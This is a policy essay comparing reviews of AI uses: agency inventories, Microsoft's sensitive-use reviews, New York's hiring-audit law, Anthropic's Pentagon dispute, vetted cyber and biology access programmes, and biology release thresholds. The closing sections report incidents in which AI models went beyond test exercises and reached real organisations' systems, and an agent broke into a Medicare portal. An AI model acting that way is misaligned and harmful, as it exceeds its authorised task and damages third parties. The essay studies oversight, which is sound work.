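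The agencies may also lack people who could do the reviewing. Contractors helped build 72 percent of the systems in full use whose developers were disclosed. From the start of 2025 until Brookings published its analysis, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. The inventories list only uses that went ahead or might, so they don't show how many proposals agencies considered and rejected. As with the four P3CO projects, the public record omits most of the information needed to judge whether the reviews work.

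### Inside Microsoft

Microsoft set up its Sensitive Uses programme in 2017. According to Microsoft's 2024 *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, employees must report a planned use of AI if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. This rule covers Microsoft's own products and projects for particular customers.

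Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page, describes how the company reviewed three uses of face recognition that a law enforcement agency wanted: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up prison check-in, and confirming prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee reported all three uses. A "Responsible AI Champ", who links staff to the central office, gathered the facts and looked for earlier decisions on similar cases. All three uses then went to a working group of experts, which can pass the hardest cases to the company's senior leaders.

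The group rejected the use of the system in traffic stops because it thought the technology was not mature enough to contain the harm from its mistakes, and the agency dropped that use. The group allowed a trial of the prison uses, on condition that people kept control of the system and the agency trained its staff. The agency also had to come back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

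The same customer got different answers for different uses of the same technology. A gate on the face recognition model could not have distinguished between those uses. The last condition also resembles Dr. Jameson's duty to return to his committee.

In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had turned down a California law enforcement agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns*. Microsoft had concluded that officers would hold innocent women and minorities for questioning too often, because the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men. Smith did not name the agency, and this may be the same case as the one on the training page.

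In most of the published examples, reviewers set conditions on the use. They worried that Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the conclusions of a radiologist's report, might mention findings that the radiologist had not made. They required that the tool stay off until the radiologist calls on it, and that the radiologist approve each draft before it enters a patient's record (Microsoft, *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, 2025). Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, was reviewed because it can act by itself. It must ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions, and it can reach only the data that the user can reach. A reviewer would have wanted the same kind of limit on access for the agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

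The caseload has grown. The 2024 report counted more than 900 submissions since 2019, 300 of them in 2023. By June 2026 the total had passed 1,900, including more than 450 in the previous twelve months, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). More than 30 percent of those recent cases involved agents or similar products, and nearly 30 percent, about 130, were custom systems for customers.

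Over the same year, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through a broader review before release. Employees answered a few factual questions about each one, and software then assigned the requirements for its level of risk. This is a small working version of the quick automatic screen that any large-scale review of AI would need. Microsoft's version has an advantage because the people answering the questions are its employees, and it can fire them for lying.

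Microsoft has stopped deciding some uses case by case. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to an international reporting scheme, distinguishes sensitive uses from "restricted" ones, for which the central office sets specific limits in advance. Turning repeated decisions into rules is easier for a programme that handles hundreds of cases a year than for a university committee that gets one hard case every few years.

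But outsiders have to take nearly all of this on trust. Microsoft chooses which cases to describe. According to its training page, reviewers have sometimes advised teams not to proceed, but the company doesn't appear to publish how often, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened with 5 of the 1,900 submissions or 200. They also can't find out whether customers kept to the conditions, or how many uses employees should have reported but didn't. Salespeople may have a reason not to report a customer's plan, because doing so could delay their own sale.

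The programme also depends on an employee hearing about the use. If a hospital asks Microsoft to build its discharge-letter software, somebody at Microsoft knows what the software is for, but quite possibly nobody there knows if the hospital's own programmers build it with a model rented through Microsoft's cloud.

### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes the city as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Employers that use an automated tool in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor check it each year for race and gender bias. They must also post the audit publicly and include a notice with the job listing.

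Suppose a hiring tool passes 50 of every 100 male applicants on to an interview, and 35 of every 100 female applicants. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so the women's "impact ratio" is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* explains that a ratio below 0.80 is a common warning sign of discrimination. The law requires employers to have the tool audited and post the results online, but it doesn't stop them from using a tool with a low ratio. Any further pressure comes from public embarrassment and older discrimination law.

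For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit.

The study can't establish whether the other 373 employers were breaking the law, because outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is violating it. Some may not use automated tools at all. Others may use one but have decided that the law doesn't apply. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers initially decide for themselves whether theirs does.

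Both the employer and the virologist make the first judgement about their own work, and both have a reason to answer no. But the virologist has to put her answer in writing, where a committee or an auditor can check it. An employer in New York who decides that the law doesn't apply signs no statement, so the city has none to sample.

The city's enforcement did little to make up for this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, AI Audits USA reports. The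 auditors did not prove any of these violations, but the gap is too wide to be explained by ordinary differences of opinion.

The audit covered the law's first two years. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes an agency that did little to look for violations on its own. Waiting for complaints works badly for this kind of law because applicants rejected by software may never learn that software was involved, especially when hardly any employers post the notice that would tell them. The city has since promised to be more active.

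The auditors are only partly independent, because the employer hires them. Three firms, one of them DCI Consulting, produced more than half of the published audits, so an employer who dislikes one auditor's methods has few alternatives, though the auditor could still lose business to a large rival. The companies that run biosafety committees for universities face a similar temptation to please their clients.

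### A supplier and its largest customer

The contract that set off Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department barred the use of its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Anthropic had relaxed its other terms for national security work. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later court opinion. On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

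On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

Anthropic sued, and on August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in Northern California, found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin held that the military could choose a different supplier but could not punish Anthropic by telling contractors to stop unrelated business with it (order summarised in Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On September 25, in a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2 to 1 that the department could exclude Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 procurement law. Anthropic was weighing its options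 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The rulings seem to let the department keep Claude out of its own systems but not punish the company by restricting its business elsewhere.

Both sides have a reasonable case. An elected government has a better claim than a software company to decide how an army fights, and a commander can't depend on a tool that its maker might withdraw during an operation. But a company may decline to sell something for a purpose it thinks the product can't safely serve, as Microsoft did with the traffic stops.

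The lawsuits are about whether a supplier may set such terms, not whether it can enforce them. Enforcement soon became a practical problem when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, the day after Hegseth's deadline. The American military chose targets with the help of Palantir's Maven software system, which reportedly ran on Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

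Nothing in that answer shows that the military broke the contract. If an officer really did decide, the strike was not autonomous warfare in the ordinary sense. But whether the use was permitted depends on whether the officer weighed the evidence or merely approved a suggestion within seconds, and Anthropic apparently had no way of knowing. Even a complete log of Claude's answers might not settle it, since it would record what the software suggested but not how carefully anybody checked.

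The model could in principle enforce the terms by refusing forbidden requests, but this would be difficult for the same reason as with the phishing email. A request to compare two satellite images looks the same whether or not a person will review the result. A supplier learns even less about how its model is used when another company stands between it and the user, as happened here. Brookings cites reports in the Wall Street Journal that the department used Claude through its contract with Palantir in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

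Microsoft got further in reviewing a different army's use of its technology. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's standard terms forbid such surveillance. An earlier review had found no evidence that the company's technology had harmed civilians in Gaza, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft aided Israel’s hostage rescue, denies tech used to harm civilians*. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees on September 25 that the company had now found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account and had shut off some of the unit's storage and AI services.

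Microsoft did this without reading the customer's data, because its privacy commitments forbid that. Its investigators used Microsoft's own financial records, emails and internal documents, and Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not get. Microsoft could enforce its terms because the service ran on its machines and it could switch the service off, but it learned of the breach from journalists.

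A supplier that can't watch a customer has most of its influence before it signs a contract. Microsoft seems to have learned this. After the inquiry ended in 2026, it promised stronger reviews of national security work before agreeing to a contract, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. At that stage, a supplier can ask for things that a contract clause alone doesn't provide, such as logs that an inspector with a security clearance may read. The military could refuse and choose another supplier.

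### Coverage, independence and refusal

| | Known extent | Who decides whether a use is covered | Who examines it | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 445 high-impact uses out of 3,611 | The agency that wants the AI | The same agency, which reports to OMB | The agency itself; refusals not public |
| Microsoft | More than 450 cases in a year | Employees who hear of the use | Microsoft's own experts | Microsoft; number of refusals not public |
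| Local Law 144 | 18 posted audits at 391 employers | The employer | An auditor the employer hires | Nobody, on the strength of a bad result |
| Anthropic's military terms | Two forbidden uses | The military, in practice | No outsider, as far as is known | Anthropic, by ending the contract |

Coverage has been best at the agencies, mostly because their decisions are documented. When an agency rules that a system isn't high-impact, the ruling appears in the data, so researchers at Brookings could count the downgrades and question the reasons. New York's employers file no such record when they decide a tool is exempt. A law requiring them to file a short statement of the reason would be a small burden and would let the city check a sample.

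None of the four review processes covers anonymous subscribers. Each begins with an organisation that has a purpose and, usually, a contract. Microsoft also reviews its consumer products, such as a version of its chatbot for health questions, but it judges each product as a whole rather than what individual people do with it.

The New York State comptroller's auditors were more independent than the other reviewers because they had no stake in the hiring tools or the city's reputation. They found far more possible problems than the city had. But they examined the enforcement agency two years after the law took effect, and they could not block any tool. The reviewers at Microsoft and in the agencies could block uses, but they work for the organisations that want to go ahead with them.

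Internal review still has value. Microsoft's experts could change Smart Impression while engineers were still building it, and they knew the product well enough to choose conditions that radiologists could accept. An outside board would have reviewed it later and known less about it. Internal review probably works best for a product that is basically useful but needs some limits. It is least convincing when the company should turn down a large contract, which is also where the lack of refusal counts matters most.

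Anthropic turned away a large contract over two uses it had defined in advance, and the customer responded by declaring the company a security risk. A smaller supplier might not have survived long enough to win in court. If a government wants someone to be able to refuse dangerous uses, including its own, that power is safer with a body that doesn't need the applicant's business.

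## Can vetted access stand in for review of dangerous uses?

In August 2026, Anthropic's filters treated virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use and passed Claude Fable 5 users' questions about them, even those from specialists, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledged that Fable was therefore not yet usable for professional biology or drug development, and promised access for scientists the company trusts.

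With vetted access, a developer unlocks model abilities for users it has checked and blocks them for everyone else. This is the closest thing AI companies have to a dual-use committee, because applicants have to explain who they are and what they want, and the company can turn them down. But a company mostly checks the customer, who can then start many projects without asking again, whereas a committee reviews the plan for a single project.

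### From application to removal

The steps are easiest to follow in cybersecurity. The October 6, 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels. Defense Access is for people who protect systems, and lets Claude help them analyse malware or check whether a security hole is real. Red Team Access adds help with building attack tools and breaking into systems whose owners have agreed to the test. Specialized Access covers these tests on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and interbank payment networks. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access.

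An organisation applies through one of its administrators, who shows a passport or similar ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside firm, holds the ID and any selfie, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification*. The organisation also gives its registration number, describes its security work and explains how it will use Claude.

To get Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must show Anthropic that its employer runs a serious security programme and that its members have recognised qualifications or a record of such work. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. The customer therefore arranges the review of each project, and Anthropic relies on the customer's word that it happens. Anthropic and the US government together examine applications for Specialized Access, and applicants must list what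 they can't do with Red Team Access.

Approval loosens only the cybersecurity filters and leaves the biology filters in place. Anthropic still forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data at every access level. Up to 75 people in an organisation can have Red Team Access and up to 25 can have Specialized Access, all from the team named in the application. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let the firm's customers give Claude instructions.

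Anthropic normally keeps participants' data so it can look for misuse. However, organisations already exempt from data retention for its strongest models can use the programme internally without Anthropic keeping their data. If someone at one of these organisations misused the access, investigators might have no conversations to read.

Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, but the programme doesn't appear to have anything like the yearly review of a DURC plan. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic aims to decide within two days on Defense Access and within two weeks on Red Team Access, although high demand is delaying the red-team decisions. Both targets are far shorter than the five months a dual-use project can wait for an approved plan.

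### Who gets in

OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. OpenAI later added higher levels for people who can show that they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Organisations fill in a form that asks how they intend to use the programme. In April, SecurityBrief US reported that OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users at the highest levels could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model with fewer restrictions on security work.

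Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April it gave its strongest model to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, which then grew fourfold to about 200 partners (CTV News, *Anthropic Mythos access to grow four-fold to about 200 Glasswing partners*). Anthropic announced plans to expand the verification programme in August, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), and the three levels followed in October.

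Life scientists have fewer options. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form is open only to organisations. The applicant must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit the organisation's mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching, but the organisation may do only the work described in its application. It must tell OpenAI if anything material changes.

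GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised model for life scientists, has its own admission process. During the preview, OpenAI staff reviewed each organisation against principles such as whether it did legitimate research, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. The company opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide on September 11, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI also sponsors access for some developers of defences against biological threats, as described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

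Anthropic is further behind in biology. Its *Expanding support for scientists* reported in late August that the first participants had joined the company's life-science access programme. Anthropic separately offers 10,000 subscriptions for academic scientists, but biologists and chemists who take one up get only Opus-class models.

| Programme | Who can apply | Known number admitted | What it opens | Who decides |
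|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Individuals and organisations | Thousands of people and hundreds of teams planned in April | Security work with fewer refusals | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Individuals and organisations | About 200 Glasswing partners; no total for the wider programme | Defensive work, then attack testing | Anthropic, with the US government for the top level |
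| OpenAI, biology | Organisations | Not public | Biology on its main models; GPT-Rosalind separately | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, biology | Scientists, in an early programme | Not public | Biology that its filters otherwise divert | Anthropic |

### Access to design tools

Like chatbots, biological design tools could help someone alter a pathogen. These are specialised programs that, for instance, predict a protein's shape or propose new proteins. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) warned that rules written for language models might work less well for these tools, because they need much less computing power to train and their makers often publish them.

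Filters also work badly here. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) point out in *Know Your Scientist* that nobody can yet reliably predict a biological molecule's function, so software that screens a tool's output may not recognise a new threat. They propose checking users instead, at three levels of scrutiny modelled on the rules that require banks to verify their customers to prevent money laundering.

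NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello, also proposes levels, but bases them on how risky each tool is. Anyone could use the harmless tools, but only validated users could use those that add to biosecurity risk. The framework, which draws on more than 20 interviews, includes criteria for judging whether users are legitimate and ways to verify it. Carter and Butchello add that managed access makes later oversight possible, because it is hard for developers to supervise users they can't identify.

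A related proposal in *Science* would set access levels for biological data, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), which compares the two. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, plans to combine both ideas in its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a shared platform where access would depend on how dangerous a data set or tool might be.

A bank can see every payment and close a customer's account, but the maker of a published design tool can't see how people use their copies or take them back. Managed access can therefore work for new tools that run on their makers' machines, but it comes too late for tools that people have already downloaded.

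### Person, institution, project and request

A developer can review four different things before it helps someone, and each check catches different mistakes.

| What the developer reviews | What this can catch | What this tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The person | False names; banned users who return | A real person with bad intentions |
| The institution | Sham companies; applicants with no scientific need | A dishonest employee of a respectable laboratory |
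| The project | An honest scientist's plan that is too dangerous | A false description; a plan that changes |
| The request | A plainly harmful question, whoever asks it | A dangerous project split into ordinary questions |

Even basic facts about a person can be hard to verify. When export controls barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company blocked everyone from using them because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*.

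Knowing something about the user helps in judging a request. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 guide from the security company Irregular to deciding which cybersecurity questions a model should answer, describes five possible responses: allow the request, allow it and monitor, allow it after some verification, refuse and monitor, or refuse. The choice should depend on how harmful the request looks, how much expertise it involves, what the user has asked before, and how recent the subject is. Help with exploiting a software flaw that became public yesterday is riskier than help with an old one that most organisations have fixed.

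Irregular bases its case for verification mainly on the level of expertise involved in a request. Blocking material from an undergraduate course does little good because it is easy to find elsewhere. Expert knowledge is harder to find, and most of the few people who need it work for known organisations that can vouch for them. Irregular accepts that any policy will refuse some honest users and help some dishonest ones.

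A case from September 2026 shows why vetting access takes more than one kind of check. Anthropic cut off researchers who had hidden their location and the purpose of their work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Some requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. Anthropic acted on the overall pattern rather than on any single request. Identity checks might have exposed some of the deception earlier. But a platform used by real scientists could well pass a check of the institution, and a reviewer would have to know what the project was to tell medical research from weapons research.

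The virology laboratory from the start of this comparison would probably do well in OpenAI's vetting. It belongs to a real university, has a lead scientist who can prove her identity, and does research that fits the university's mission. If it later decided to connect the model to its sequence-design software, it would have to report that as a material change.

OpenAI's published requirements concern whether the laboratory is credible and its purpose legitimate. They don't include the P3CO group's questions about safer methods and about benefit and risk. The university's own committee might not ask those questions either, because the July 2026 policy leaves out most purely computational work. A credible laboratory with a legitimate purpose could therefore pass every check even if its plan were reckless.

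Companies do review projects in a few places. Anthropic requires separate approval for each security product. It also funds rare disease research, and grant projects that run into its biology filters may be eligible for exemptions, according to *Rare disease research grants*. These arrangements come closest to a dual-use committee, though each covers only a small part of what the companies' customers do.

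Vetted access improves on committee review most for anonymous subscribers, who have no project to review. They get ordinary help, and filters block or divert their hazardous questions without anyone having to work out what they want. To get more help with security work from Anthropic, they would have to give up their anonymity by showing a passport. To get more help with biology from OpenAI, they would need the backing of an organisation. A biology student with an honest interest in virology loses some help but can still ask a supervisor to apply.

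### Objections and replies

Checking a customer is of little use if a thief or a colleague later uses the account. Anthropic tries to prevent this with login rules. From December 15, 2026, even Defense Access will require a phishing-resistant login and will no longer allow long-lived keys, the codes that let software connect to the model. Red team members must also have passed background checks and use devices that their organisation controls. OpenAI asks its biology customers about reporting channels for misconduct, controls on insiders and a named person who oversees access, and requires them to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These precautions make theft harder, but the companies mostly rely on customers' word that they are in place. They also do little to stop an authorised scientist who decides to misuse the model, so the main defence against that is monitoring requests.

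The programmes also favour established institutions. A university has a registration number, a security department and staff to handle the paperwork, while an independent biologist has no way to join OpenAI's biology programme. Anthropic has handled this better in cybersecurity. Independent researchers can get Defense Access, and a small testing firm without the usual accreditations can qualify for Red Team Access if it has two certified testers, evidence of recent work and a year in business. Biology programmes could do something similar, such as letting an established laboratory vouch for an outsider. Some preference for institutions is still reasonable, because an employer can supervise and discipline a scientist, but that preference shouldn't depend on the institution's size.

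The companies are judging their own customers. OpenAI charges for GPT-Rosalind, so refusing a customer can cost it a sale. It also makes biology customers cover its liability to third parties if they break the terms. This gives customers a good reason to comply, but OpenAI then bears less of the cost if it admits the wrong customer. Anthropic has a further conflict because it works with drug makers such as Bristol Myers Squibb and has begun discovering drugs itself, according to its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026). It may have to decide whether a competitor's laboratory gets its best model.

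A company whose model helped a terrorist would suffer badly for it, which probably deters companies from approving the most dangerous customers for the revenue. That risk doesn't protect a competitor whose application the company ignores. Governments provide some outside scrutiny. The American government takes part in Anthropic's top-level cyber reviews, and OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US and British AI institutes to test the model and its safeguards, according to SecurityBrief UK. But testing a model is different from checking who was given access to it. Both companies reserve the right to end access at their own discretion, and neither appears to offer an appeal to anyone outside the company. The commercial biosafety committees also depend on their customers' fees, but they work under federal rules that they didn't write.

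Honest researchers do lose time and help to these safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which describes a scheme for selected institutions, that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". When Anthropic narrowed Fable's biology filters in August, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Anthropic came to think that Fable could safely handle those requests, many of which were everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Still, a diverted user gets an answer from a capable model, and a company can loosen a filter later but can't take back dangerous help. That justifies starting with broad filters, provided the company narrows them quickly and opens a route for professionals at the same time. Anthropic narrowed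 its filters within months but has been slow to open a route for professionals.

Finally, someone every company refuses can turn to open-weight models and published design tools, which are improving, partly thanks to the same companies. *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes how Claude made more than 30 open-source biology models about four times faster on average in just under four weeks. Anthropic is publishing the improved code, though only a month earlier Fable's filters had treated molecular design as too risky for the public.

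The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. In earlier work, Claude had designed new proteins by combining several open tools as skillfully as an expert would, and Anthropic had let it spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target. Anybody could get the tools, but few had the skill to combine them. Restricting the strongest models keeps that skill scarce, but only until an open-weight model can do the same work.

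### Evidence on misuse and delay

The September case is the best public evidence that these safeguards stop anything, but it is limited. Anthropic found people who were deceiving it and cut them off, but "possible bioweapon research" is only a suspicion. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the researchers were building a weapon, studying a disease or getting around a ban on their region. They may also have carried on with another model. Anthropic caught them by monitoring use, which a company needs to do with or without vetted access.

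The 85 percent figure is the best available measure of the burden on research, but it counts requests, not delayed or abandoned experiments. Anthropic admits that its red-team reviews are running late but doesn't say by how much. For biology, neither company appears to publish how long applicants wait or how many it refuses.

The company could easily publish yearly totals of applications, refusals, removals and reversed decisions without revealing anything useful to an attacker. These totals wouldn't show how many admitted users should have been refused. To find out, an outside body could submit invented applications that should be refused, with the company's consent but without telling its reviewers. If reviewers wrongly admitted one in ten such applicants, 30 applications would expose at least one mistake about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). The same body could submit honest but unusual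 applications, from a small college or a laboratory in a poor country, and count how many the reviewers refuse.

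## What can a gate on the model stop, and where does it fail?

A company has to decide whether to release a model, and with what safeguards, before it decides which customers get the model's full abilities. Outsiders can see how this gate works in Anthropic's 2026 biology decisions because the company publishes a system card, a long report on its tests, with each new model.

### Two thresholds for biology

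Anthropic tests a model for dangerous abilities, compares the results with thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, chooses matching safeguards, and then decides whether to release the model. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new type of weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

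The table shows the automated test results for Claude Mythos 5.1, the version before Anthropic's current top model. For some tests, Anthropic used a variant not trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do.

| What the test measured | Level that Anthropic considers notable | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to obtain a virus, in two long tasks | 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
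| Answering virology questions that include images | 0.22, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA orders that get past suppliers' screening | All ten pathogens | One of ten |
| Designing RNA sequences, against 57 human specialists | Better than three quarters of them | Reached |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a specialised program | Reached |

The model reached every level except the one for DNA orders, and Anthropic is dropping that test because it doubts the scores show whether a design would work in a laboratory. The verdict on the higher threshold therefore depended mostly on people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, also points this out.

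Experts in virology and weapons defence tried to plan an attack with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 to 4. Nobody gave a 4, which meant insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The model rarely offered new ideas, presented some guesses as figures, and was too optimistic about its plans until somebody challenged them. Anthropic considered such weaknesses disqualifying for CB-2.

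Another exercise, by contrast, suggests that a model can come uncomfortably close to replacing scarce expertise. Five teams, each pairing biologists with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Some teams had specialists in plant disease and others had general microbiologists, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans apart. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise covered only planning, however, not laboratory work.

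Anthropic has judged several models to be below CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds. In June 2026 it put Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated that model as having reached the lower threshold but not CB-2. In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

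These verdicts determined the models' safeguards, but none kept a model off the market. The lower threshold brings filters on conversations, controls on who may bypass them, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and security against theft. Anthropic also put stricter biology filters on all of these models, even though it had judged them below CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that companies already make many decisions in this grey area and should write down warning levels for it. That seems sensible, because outsiders can't check a company against an unwritten level.

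A developer can also release one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has the strong filters, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

### Harm that needs no application

Use-specific review starts when somebody proposes a use, so it usually doesn't cover an engineer trying out a new model inside the company that made it, and it never covers someone who has stolen the model.

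A gate can cover internal use because it applies as soon as the model exists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an unreleased system called only "Model 2" and describes a review before internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that the company limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A committee could also review internal uses if the company submitted them, but the purpose of an agent that writes code across a company's systems is hardly better defined than the anonymous subscriber's.

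Whoever steals a model's weights can run it without its filters, so the weights have to be secured before the model is worth stealing. A gate can require this security before training continues. Similarly, a developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still decide not to, but once they are published, nobody can refuse access to them.

A model can also cause harm by itself while someone is using it for an approved purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated computer network. The model ran without its usual cyber safeguards, and the institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

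In four other tests, Claude models got into outside organisations' real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search, of about 141,000 records, had left out the relevant ones. The company then searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

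A reviewer who asked only about purpose would have approved all of these tests, as well as the research task of the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. At a gate, the developer can hold back the model itself and retrain it. But these incidents all happened during testing, so a gate at release would have come too late for the organisations affected. The developer also needs a gate before the first test that could reach the internet.

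### The weak link between compute and danger

The American state laws apply their gate-like duties to models above a certain amount of training compute. Anthropic's recent models show that this amount is a poor measure of danger. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 come from the same training and so have the same compute total, but an attacker could do far more with Mythos. Opus 5.5 costs 40 percent less to run than the previous Opus model, yet it performs as well as Fable 5.1 on most work (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026)).

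A model's abilities also depend on what people give it after training. Mythos 5.1 did better at designing RNA sequences when testers gave it eight reports on earlier attempts and 24 hours instead of two. Anthropic also found that better tools and instructions partly made up for some of the weaknesses it had considered disqualifying. So a model that passes its tests could be more dangerous months later without any further training, because its users have learned to work with it. Compute is still an easy way to choose which models to test, but it can't replace the tests.

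### What the tests can miss

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below the higher threshold but doubted that Anthropic's method would predict a sudden jump in ability. He also wanted to know what result would have changed the verdict. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the Mythos 5.2 teams' plans without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. The estimate nearly doubled between two models released seven weeks apart, yet Mowshowitz still called the overall improvement modest. If nobody sets a numerical cutoff beforehand, each new model can seem only slightly more capable than the last, and there is never an obvious point at which to stop.

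Anthropic concedes some of this. It says short tests may not capture the danger from general improvements that make biological research more productive. Its August report also lists a sudden change in abilities as a limit on its assessment of misalignment.

Testing can also miss rare behaviour. The UK institute caught something that Mythos 5 did in about a fifth of its runs. If the model had done it once in 1,000 runs, 43 runs would have had only about a 4 percent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.999⁴³). Testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it, and a popular model may well run that many times in a minute.

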